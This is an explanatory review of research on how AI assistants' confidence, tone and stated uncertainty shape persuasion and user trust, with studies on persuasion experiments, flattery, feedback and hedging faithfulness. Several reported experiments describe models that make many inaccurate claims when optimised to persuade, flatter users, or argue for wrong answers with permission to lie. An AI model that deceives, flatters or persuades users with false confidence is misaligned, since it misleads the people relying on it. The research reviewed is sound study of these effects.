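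Training made a difference too. In one method, a reward model predicted how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. The system generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. In another, the models trained on examples of conversations that had persuaded people. The researchers also compared two releases of GPT-4o that differed in how OpenAI had trained them. They used another language model to check the accuracy of claims, after testing its judgments against those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows changes in percentage points:

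| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (same models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With the March version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other prompts.

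Much of the gain in persuasion came with an increase in the number of checkable claims. This number explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiments' conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained for release. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

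The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of whatever makes a model persuasive than the reason it persuades.

None of the eight strategies changed confident tone alone. The number of claims can also affect how certain a model seems. As with expert personas, specific details can make a response sound confident without any words that express certainty, so a model that makes 22 checkable claims may sound very sure of its case. To separate the effect of confident tone from that of the number of claims, researchers would have to give people the same facts with and without hedges.

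### Whether confident wording explains AI's success

Two studies counted the confident words that persuaders used, and they reached different conclusions.

The first, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had people take a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question. In a live chat, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding tried to steer them towards one of the answers, which was wrong about half the time. People gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human partners. When the suggested answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

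Claude used more "maximizers" (words such as "completely" and "totally" that express the extreme of a scale) than the human partners did, and people tended to comply more with partners who used them. In the researchers' statistical model, maximizers accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's lead of nearly eight. Claude also hedged less than the human partners, but hedging had no detectable relationship with compliance.

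This is weak evidence that confident words persuade, because the researchers didn't control which words each persuader used. People who write "totally" may also differ in how they argue, and a word count can't distinguish "I'm totally sure" from "that's a totally different question". A second model, DeepSeek v3, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that confident words didn't explain AI's persuasive advantage. They studied nearly 19,000 conversations, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The AI systems changed political opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The models used fewer maximizers, fewer intensifying words such as "deeply", and fewer hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all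 three didn't reduce the models' lead.

Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its lead. Its replies shrank from about 294 words to 55, and its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits cut nearly 12 points out of 100 from people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, and six or seven points from their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. The AI mainly became less informative, but it also became less pleasant to talk to, so the experiment can't rule out that its manner had some effect.

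The different tasks may explain why the studies' findings on confident words conflict. A persuader can't say much about a trivia question with two possible answers, so an emphatic "totally" may make more difference there than in a political argument, which leaves more room for facts.

The people in the political conversations were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while the effect of talking to a human persuader was not.

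People taking the quiz were better at noticing errors, perhaps because they knew some of the answers. Claude became less able to mislead them as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question. Compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after cases in which Claude had argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance did not fall in this way among quiz takers with human partners, which is evidence against the explanation that well-informed people are just harder to persuade. The result supports the idea, from the feedback view, that people discount a source once they can see its mistakes.

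### Whether listeners become surer of themselves

A confident source can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021), in *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, tested this by asking people to guess weights from photographs and estimate how their guesses ranked against other people's.

In one experiment, 425 people first saw two sample answers, supposedly from an earlier participant. This partner had performed poorly, ranking at about the 25th percentile, and participants could see that. For some, the partner had claimed to be at about the 90th percentile, and for others at about the 27th. A third group saw the same photographs without a partner's answers. The table shows how far people then misjudged their own rank:

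| Partner | Average error in people's estimates of their own rank |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | 15 percentile points too high |
| Realistic | 11 percentile points too low |
| None | 2 percentile points too low (not significant) |

In a later experiment with 248 people, some partners were highly skilled and others weren't. Participants became more confident after seeing a confident partner, and the partner's skill made no detectable difference. They knew the overconfident partner's claims were unrealistic, and they rated that partner as having the least influence on them.

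This is a problem for the feedback view, because people who see an overconfident source's errors may stop believing it but still absorb its confidence.

The effect lasted for several days and carried over to a different task. This is harder to explain if participants who saw someone claim the 90th percentile were only copying a high number, without feeling any more capable. People picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group, so an assistant's confidence might not spread to users who regard it as an outsider.

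*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that confidence can spread from an AI to the people working with it. In the study, 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI gave its confidence in each prediction as a percentage. Its average confidence was 80.4% and it was right 80% of the time, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall.

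Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's, and stayed closer to it when they went back to working alone. Some became more confident and others less, so the AI wasn't simply reassuring people. The effect was weaker when participants were told immediately whether they were right, and it was no longer statistically significant once they were working alone again.

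Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. Within this group, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's were worse calibrated. Even a well-calibrated assistant can therefore make its users more overconfident if they adopt its confidence without becoming as accurate.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change, although participants' accuracy didn't improve. The AI was also a simple prediction program that displayed numbers, so the results can't show what effect a chatbot's tone would have.

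In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly gave some of them a plan written by GPT-4. Receiving the advice made people more confident both in the AI and in their own planning. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they hadn't checked it thoroughly and tended to miss an important step that the researchers had removed from each AI plan. The experiment didn't compare different tones, so a dull plan might have had the same effect as an enthusiastic one.

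Showing an assistant's uncertainty can make users less sure of their own answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model and rated their confidence in their final answers. Their confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5 when they saw no information about the model's uncertainty, 4.09 when they saw a measure of uncertainty for its whole answer, and 3.96 when they saw one for the relations within the answer. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens didn't significantly change their confidence in their own answers. None of these displays significantly changed how confident people were in the model's answers. If hedged wording works the same way, an assistant that says "I think it's Canberra" might make users less sure of their own answer, even if they trust the assistant as much as before.

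## Whether users learn from an assistant's record

Most experiments on an assistant's tone let people use the assistant only briefly. Regular users have longer to find out how often it is wrong, and on the feedback view they should eventually lose trust in an overconfident assistant. In experiments, people do learn from an assistant's mistakes when someone tells them which answers were wrong. Without that information, they have kept following an assistant that was wrong every time.

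### Assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues used 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Many have counterintuitive answers. For example, one asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool; the level falls. Participants got about half the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

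They answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to lie. In the first four conversations, which established its record, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to the AI's answer:

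| Experiment | AI always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third: sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth: sure, with feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |

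Feedback meant seeing the correct answer after each conversation. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to whether people followed it. The third experiment is the best test of this because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, whereas the first two ran at different times with different people.

The 61% in the first experiment overstates people's loyalty to a bad assistant. They had barely had an opinion on the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, people were on average 95% confident in a correct answer, so hardly any would have switched by chance. Still, nearly half of those who hadn't been told that the assistant had already misled them four times gave up that answer for the assistant's.

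Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. The second experiment fits this well, since about nine in ten people followed an assistant whose record they didn't know. The third fits less well, because people who knew the assistant had been right four times followed it 67% of the time, compared with 38% for people who had the same conversations without feedback. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A good record probably adds trust when people start out sure of their own answer.

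That extra trust hurt users when the assistant was wrong. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong in the fifth conversation, and it persuaded two thirds of the people who had seen it do well to give up the correct answer. A record shows how often a source has been right, but not whether its latest answer is right. Calibrated certainty could warn users when an answer is doubtful. For example, an assistant with an excellent record could say it was only 55% sure of its latest answer.

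Some people spotted errors without help. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet in the fifth conversation they were just as willing to follow an assistant that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, people who notice an error may still need confirmation of it before they discount the source.

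Even with confirmation, participants' trust in the assistant didn't match their reliance on it. In the first experiment, they gave the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, shortly after most of them had followed it. They also couldn't tell why it had been wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

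These results come from narrow samples. The first three experiments used 671 psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had less reason to be careful than someone asking about a medical symptom or a mortgage. The questions also had surprising answers, which makes a false argument harder to recognise. An assistant that argues for the wrong answer four times in a row is an extreme case. The half-right assistant is more realistic, and it also lost followers when participants got feedback, though in the first experiment the drop from 95% to 80% wasn't quite statistically significant.

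### Bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, half the participants had no conversation. They saw one message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. These hints changed 17% of final answers, compared with 42% for conversations, but the assistant's record had a similar effect on both. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed a hint from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

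People can therefore learn from a source's record when the source has little or no manner. Jones and colleagues think the same simple learning may explain the results for conversations. People would learn how reliable the source is, as they might with a barometer, and the AI's skill at arguing would separately add to its influence. The evidence is mixed. For hints, the record's effect on how many people switched was not significantly smaller than for conversations, but its effect on their confidence was about half as large.

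The fourth experiment added human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions to persuade. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. As the table shows, people followed the AI more often after a perfect record than after a mixed one. The record made little difference for human advisers, whom people followed 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

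The human advisers were at a disadvantage because they had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, whether or not they understood it. One told a participant that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". An adviser who gives a silly reason for a correct answer may gain little credibility, just as confident speakers in the witness experiments lost trust when their evidence turned out to be weak. The result is weak evidence of how AI would compare with a physics teacher.

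### Flattery and success

Jones and colleagues also looked for strategies associated with successful persuasion. A language model labelled more than 3,500 conversations for features such as mathematical arguments, analogies, false statements and compliments. Among conversations in which the AI and the participant started with different answers, flattery had the strongest association with success. When the researchers considered the features together, the odds that the AI succeeded were 1.83 times as high if it had flattered the participant. If the chance of success without flattery were 50%, that would mean a 65% chance with it.

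The figure is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. An assistant may write "great thinking!" because the user has started to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the AI's first message and accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The association was stronger, with odds 2.49 times as high. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, but only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could rule it out.

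Friendliness in general didn't have the same association. Asking about people's experiences or hobbies had no reliable link to success. Acknowledging someone's point before correcting it, as in "I get why you'd think that", was linked to failure when the researchers considered it alone. GPT-5, the AI adviser in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments.

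If flattery does work, feedback may do little to stop it, because a wrong answer can't disprove a compliment.

### Five confident mistakes

The assistants in those experiments differed in accuracy, and the researchers didn't control how certain the assistants sounded. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues controlled both accuracy and stated confidence. Their participants played 60 rounds of a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each round they saw a question, the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the result. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

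One group of 39 people saw only normal rounds, in which the system was right 70% of the time and its stated confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Another group of 30 saw ten normal rounds, then five in which the system was wrong but stated 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds.

Those five answers had a lasting effect. In the last 20 rounds, the second group still bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in the first group. They were judging the system's answers almost as well as the first group (90% correct against 92%), so they stayed cautious longer than they needed to, which cost them money. In other groups, a single confident mistake had no clear effect. Five correct answers given with low confidence did reduce bets, but not as much as five confident mistakes.

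The size of the bet is an imperfect measure of trust, because participants bet on their own judgment and could bet heavily that the system was wrong. A small bet shows that a participant no longer knew how to interpret the system's confidence, which is related to distrust but not the same. The game also made the mistakes unusually obvious. In normal rounds, the system was never wrong when its confidence was above 55%, so five errors in a row at 70% or more stood out. Real assistants are often confidently wrong, and their users may never have seen such a reliable pattern.

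The feedback view predicts both Dhuliawala and colleagues' finding that users are quick to punish mistakes and Jones and colleagues' finding that users can ignore them altogether. Every player in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game learned the result of every round, so the game should be compared with Jones and colleagues' feedback groups, in which four wrong answers also reduced reliance. Without feedback, players could not have known that those five rounds were different, and would probably have bet more on them because the stated confidence was high.

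### How much each result teaches

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for overconfidence as well as resent it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, from its stated confidence alone. One version of the AI was overconfident. It was right only half the time, but typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. People accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but 19% in the last ten, because they had learned to require higher stated confidence before believing an answer.

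This worked because the AI's confidence still separated its good answers from its bad ones. If an assistant states 90% for everything, or writes "definitely" in every reply, users can't learn a confidence level above which to trust it. Feedback can then only teach them to trust all its answers less.

People may also learn less from each result than these experiments suggest. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

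Some of this may be reasonable. The researchers compared people with an ideal learner who starts with a belief p about the AI's accuracy, held as firmly as if it rested on S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the learner's belief should be:

New belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 80%, with S equal to 10, should go up to 82% after one right answer and down to 73% after one wrong one. A two-point change is easy to leave out when moving a slider. Biswas and colleagues similarly warn that an unchanged estimate could reflect rounding or a small unreported change rather than a failure to learn. Estimates were more likely to move when the result was more surprising.

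The formula also shows that even an ideal learner would be slow to detect moderate overconfidence. Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 90% of the time, again with S equal to 10, when the true figure is 70%. After checking ten answers and finding seven right, the user should still estimate 80%. After 50 answers, with 35 right, the estimate should be 73%. Few people check 50 of an assistant's answers and learn for certain which were wrong.

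### Two forecasting assistants

Forecasting is a useful test of how people treat overconfident advice before they can know whether it is good. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) had 991 people make six forecasts in November 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea across the Mediterranean in December. Everyone could consult an AI assistant as they worked.

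One group used GPT-4 Turbo with a "superforecasting" prompt, based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. The prompt instructed the model to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened) and to give a range as well as a best estimate. Another group used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

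Users of both versions of GPT-4 Turbo made smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the careful assistant and 28% with the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result, apparently because many people confused that figure with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the overconfident one, and the difference was significant. The researchers hadn't planned to exclude the question, so this second result needs to be replicated.

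These figures can't show whether users distinguished good advice from bad. Each participant saw only one assistant, and the outcomes weren't known until more than five weeks later, so participants could judge the advice only by the quality of its reasoning. If the result excluding the Bitcoin question is right, users of the overconfident assistant didn't fully make up for its faults, but they may have noticed some of them.

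The results for single questions don't settle whether users learn from an assistant's record. When the researchers asked each assistant directly for the number of arrivals by sea, the overconfident one overshot by 471% and the careful one by 20%. Yet the overconfident assistant's users did about as well on that question as the control group, which had no forecast to copy. On the number of commercial flights in operation, they did better than the careful assistant's users, even though their assistant's forecast was much worse. To find out what people noticed, researchers would need to record each user's forecasts before and after the advice, and ask how much they trusted the advice.

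The experiment is also a weak test of the harm overconfidence does. Schoenegger and colleagues scored a single number for each question, so a person who was far too sure of a forecast got the same score as one who gave the same number with sensible doubts. That difference would matter to a charity deciding how many spare beds to keep for new arrivals. And because the control group also had an AI, the study doesn't show that an overconfident assistant is better than none.

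### How soon errors show in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, as Jones and colleagues point out, feedback may come late, may depend on many things besides the advice, or may never come at all. Common uses of assistants differ a great deal in this respect:

| Use | When a mistake shows | How clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Code that crashes | Within seconds | Very clearly, though the user may have caused it |
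| Code that runs but gives a wrong total | Perhaps never | Only if someone checks the total |
| A shop's opening hours | On arrival | Very clearly |
| A forecast | On a known date | Clearly for a definite prediction, but a 70% chance takes many forecasts to test |
| Medical advice | After days or years | Poorly, since people often recover or get worse regardless |
| Advice about a quarrel with a sister | Often never | Hardly at all |

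Programmers should therefore be among the best judges of an assistant's record, at least for errors that stop a program from running, and people who ask about their health or families should be among the worst. An assistant that matches its tone to the task, as Shi and colleagues recommend, would be warmest in emotional conversations, where users are least likely to find out that it was wrong.

Experience with one kind of task can also affect trust in another. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia and maths questions and made the system confidently wrong about only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. They tested only the spread of mistrust, but trust might spread in the same way. Someone whose assistant has written working code might then trust it too much when they ask about chest pain.

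Users can get feedback on an assistant by checking its answers, but many don't. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help and were free to search the web. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, rather than on the particular answer. The people most likely to trust a bad assistant may therefore be the least likely to discover how often it is wrong.

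### Lively tone with a good or bad record

No published study appears to have varied both an assistant's liveliness and its record in the same experiment. Jones and colleagues varied the record, but in their first experiment, whose prompt they published, they gave every assistant the same instructions to be "concise, casual, and conversational" and to build rapport. Dhuliawala and colleagues' system had no personality.

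*The Decision to Verify* comes closest to testing this. Half of its participants had a warm chatbot and half a neutral one, and those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. But every participant got three right answers and three wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that warmth can make errors more believable, but not whether warmth preserves trust in an assistant whose errors are known.

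*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, removed accuracy as a factor. An assistant argued against experts about the budget for flood barriers in a fictional city, and neither side had the correct answer. Adding greetings, praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive unless it also tailored its explanations to the user's background. These additions had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Warmth doesn't always increase an assistant's influence, so it's hard to guess how it would change users' response to a bad record.

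To measure that effect, researchers could adapt Jones and colleagues' third experiment. They would write each reply with a fixed level of stated certainty, then make a lively version with the same claims and hedges. Each participant would use a plain or lively assistant with a good or bad record, and would either receive feedback or not. In the last conversation, the assistant should be right for half of the participants, so that following it isn't always a mistake.

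The main result would be how much of the penalty for a bad record liveliness removes:

Protection = (plain, good record − plain, bad record) − (lively, good record − lively, bad record)

Each term is the share of people who follow the assistant's final answer. With feedback, the penalty in the third experiment was 67 − 21 = 46 percentage points. If liveliness halved that penalty, the protection would be 23 points. Researchers would need about 130 people in each of the four feedback groups for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and many more to detect a smaller one.

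If the feedback view is right, the protection should be close to zero, because people who know an assistant's record would rely on that record regardless of tone. If plausible deniability extends to text, the protection should be positive. It could also be negative, if people feel more let down by a charming assistant than by a dull one. The groups without feedback would show whether people are more likely to follow a lively assistant when they don't know its record.

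## Whether a lively assistant can state its uncertainty accurately

Feedback lets users correct for an assistant's overconfidence after they have seen its mistakes. An assistant that stated its doubts accurately could warn them beforehand, and on the separability view it could do so without losing its character. For this to work, the model's internal confidence has to match how often it is right, its words have to match its internal confidence, and readers have to take the words as the model means them. Any of these links can fail:

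| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and internal confidence | The model answers Sydney ten times out of ten. |
| Internal confidence and words | The model answers Canberra six times out of ten, but writes "It's definitely Canberra!" |
| Words and the reader's impression | The model writes "I think it's Canberra" when it is 60% sure, and the reader takes this to mean 85%. |

Wording that understates a model's confidence can also cancel out its overconfidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answers, gets 70% of them right and introduces them with "I think", which users take to mean 70%. The users get accurate guidance by luck. A new persona that dropped the "I think" would mislead them, even if it didn't change the model's knowledge or internal confidence.

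Three studies from 2026 tested these links, but none used an engaging persona in its main experiments. Their results show how well assistants do in a fairly neutral voice, which is the standard a lively assistant would have to match.

### Internal confidence and accuracy

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters were the best calibrated measure of confidence, followed in order by how often a model repeated its answer, hedged sentences, and stated percentages. The confidence that models expressed in words or numbers was sometimes below 25%, even though the most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance of being correct.

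Asking for a hedged sentence also changed the models' letter probabilities. The calibration error of these probabilities was 0.11 when the models simply answered, but 0.28 when they had to express their confidence in words after seeing five examples. An instruction about wording can therefore change a model's internal confidence. A persona prompt is largely an instruction about wording too, so researchers should measure internal confidence separately for each persona.

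### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

People and models may use hedges differently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, its users could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether 13 models were at least consistent in this way. The models answered questions from 11 datasets and were told to be succinct and to use at most one epistemic marker per sentence when uncertain.

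The researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence from repeated samples, then averaged it over all sentences containing a given marker, such as "probably". If a model's confidence in three sentences with "probably" was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the marker's value for that model would be 0.8.

To see whether these values held up, they used them to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same markers. The table shows the average error for four of the models, along with how much the values of different markers varied (their standard deviation divided by their average):

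| Model | Error on the same dataset | Error on other datasets | Variation between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.29 |

Someone who worked out what GPT-5's hedges meant in one subject and applied those meanings to another would be off by an average of 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much more consistent, but partly because its hedges barely differed. If their average value was 0.80, a variation of 0.08 means they were typically only about six points from that average. This makes its hedges easy to predict, but about as uninformative as stating 70% for every answer.

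Most models seemed to rank their markers in a similar order across datasets, but this depended heavily on sentences with no marker. When the researchers excluded these sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Presumably, the models were more confident in statements they didn't hedge, but didn't consistently distinguish between markers such as "probably" and "perhaps".

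These failures occurred without an engaging persona, so if an enthusiastic assistant hedges unreliably, the problem may come from the underlying model. The persona could still make it worse in ways the study would have missed. The researchers discarded any sentence with more than one marker, such as "I think it's definitely Canberra!", and an excitable character might write many such sentences.

### Training a model to express its doubts

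*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* tries to repair the link between words and internal confidence in two stages. The first teaches a model to attach an accurate confidence score to each sentence:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, with a score for every sentence.
2. The researchers compare each score with the model's internal confidence, estimated from repeated samples. If four of an answer's five scores are close enough, the answer's faithfulness is 0.8.
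3. The model predicts that figure for itself.
4. Training favours faithful answers, and favours them more when the prediction was good.

The quality of the prediction is Z = 1 − (predicted − actual)². If the actual figure is 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 gives a Z of 0.99, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 0.64. When an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies its credit for faithfulness by 1 + Z, which is 1.99 for the first prediction and 1.64 for the second. Other rewards cover accuracy, calibration and format.

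In the second stage, another model rewrites the text for hedges and style. A developer could add a lively voice here, with the confidence scores already fixed.

The researchers trained models on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested them on ten datasets, including maths. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Original | Trained, confidence in numbers | Trained and rewritten, confidence in words |
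|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them express uncertainty faithfully. Two small models therefore did better than much larger ones, which suggests that developers could improve this without waiting for more capable models. The rewriting also barely reduced faithfulness, which is the most encouraging result for the separability view. But the main results don't include a warm, funny or enthusiastic style, and a rewriter instructed to be effusive might be more likely to change the hedges.

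The paper's headline claim is that its feedback improves on standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure is for Qwen, where the standard method had left faithfulness slightly below the original model's. The improvement for Llama was about 9%.

Hedges that match a model's internal confidence are only as useful as that confidence is accurate. After the full training, Llama's hedges matched its internal confidence well, but that confidence was a poor guide to the truth. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by being 50% sure of everything. Qwen's internal confidence was more accurate, with a score of 0.19.

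### How readers take the words

To learn how people interpret a model's hedges, Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Ten people per language each read 80 answers. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to being right.

The average range was 23 points wide in English (39% to 61%) and 29 points wide in Hindi. Even if a model chose its words perfectly, many readers would be unable to tell whether it was 60% or 75% sure. The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers excluded three of the ten Hindi readers and two of the ten Chinese readers, whose ratings of very certain or very uncertain phrases fell outside set limits.

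Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence in the least certain phrases than English readers did, and Japanese readers saw less confidence in the most certain ones. The phrases themselves may explain some of these differences, since GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language and native speakers didn't check all of them first. But a company that uses one persona worldwide can't assume that a translated "I think" conveys the same doubt.

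The researchers also compared readers' likely impressions with accuracy, which tests all three links at once. They built a program that predicts how people would read a hedge and applied it to medium-sized models' answers to open questions. The calibration error was 49 percentage points, which is far too large for anyone to rely on the wording, though it doesn't show whether readers would have been too trusting or too doubtful.

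In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people read more doubt into a hedge when the speaker usually sounded certain. A lively assistant that usually sounds certain could therefore widen the gap between the uncertainty it states and the uncertainty people perceive.

### One answer, with and without its doubt

Suppose a gardener asks an assistant why a blue hydrangea has come back pink, and the assistant's model generates ten answers. All ten include the fact that the plant needs aluminium for blue flowers and takes it up from acidic soil. Seven give a loss of acidity as the cause, and three give a fertiliser high in phosphate.

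The assistant could ignore the disagreement:

> Hydrangeas are such drama queens! Blue flowers need aluminium, which the plant can only drink up from acidic soil. Your soil has lost its acidity, so a dose of aluminium sulphate will bring on a blue comeback!

Or it could report it in the same voice:

> Hydrangeas are so fussy! Blue flowers need aluminium, which the plant can only absorb from acidic soil. My best guess is that your soil has lost its acidity, but a high-phosphate fertiliser can have the same effect. I'd test the soil first, and if it's no longer acidic, aluminium sulphate can bring the blue back!

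The revised reply keeps the jokes and exclamation marks. It states the chemistry without hedging, because the model's ten answers agreed on it, and hedges the diagnosis, where they differed. "My best guess" is vague, and "I'd give it seven chances in ten" would be more exact and no less playful, though OpenAI's default is to avoid such figures. Both wordings reflect the model's internal confidence, but that confidence may not be calibrated.

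### What developers promise and what they measure

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks assistants both to show "frank, genuine friendliness" and to be open about where they are speculating. Several of the Spec's sample answers show warmth turning into false certainty. For example, when a user who has cheated asks whether his girlfriend will ever forgive him, OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a white lie.

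Other samples show that a lively answer can be hedged. When a birdwatcher asks about small yellow birds, the Spec recommends a reply that they "might be warblers or goldfinches". It criticizes a gushing version as overeager, but that version is also hedged ("could be warblers or maybe even goldfinches"). It also criticizes a dry version, which sounds the most certain of the three ("are likely").

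The policy may have a weakness in how it ranks its rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can shift some defaults, such as tone, without asking, for instance by writing casually, but can change others, such as truthfulness, only with an explicit instruction. The October version puts "Express uncertainty" in the same easily shifted category as "Be warm". A chatty user might therefore get fewer hedges as well as more jokes. Two firmer rules limit this risk. The assistant must not mislead people, and it must check, hedge or decline when it isn't confident enough of its facts.

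According to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own standards, Anthropic also trains its Claude models for character, using a "constitution" of principles to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Neither trait requires false certainty, but a list of intended traits doesn't show how a model behaves.

OpenAI makes the same distinction about its Spec, which it describes as partly a target. It adds that personality and calibrated uncertainty often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. This fits the separability view and also means that success with one is no evidence of success with the other.

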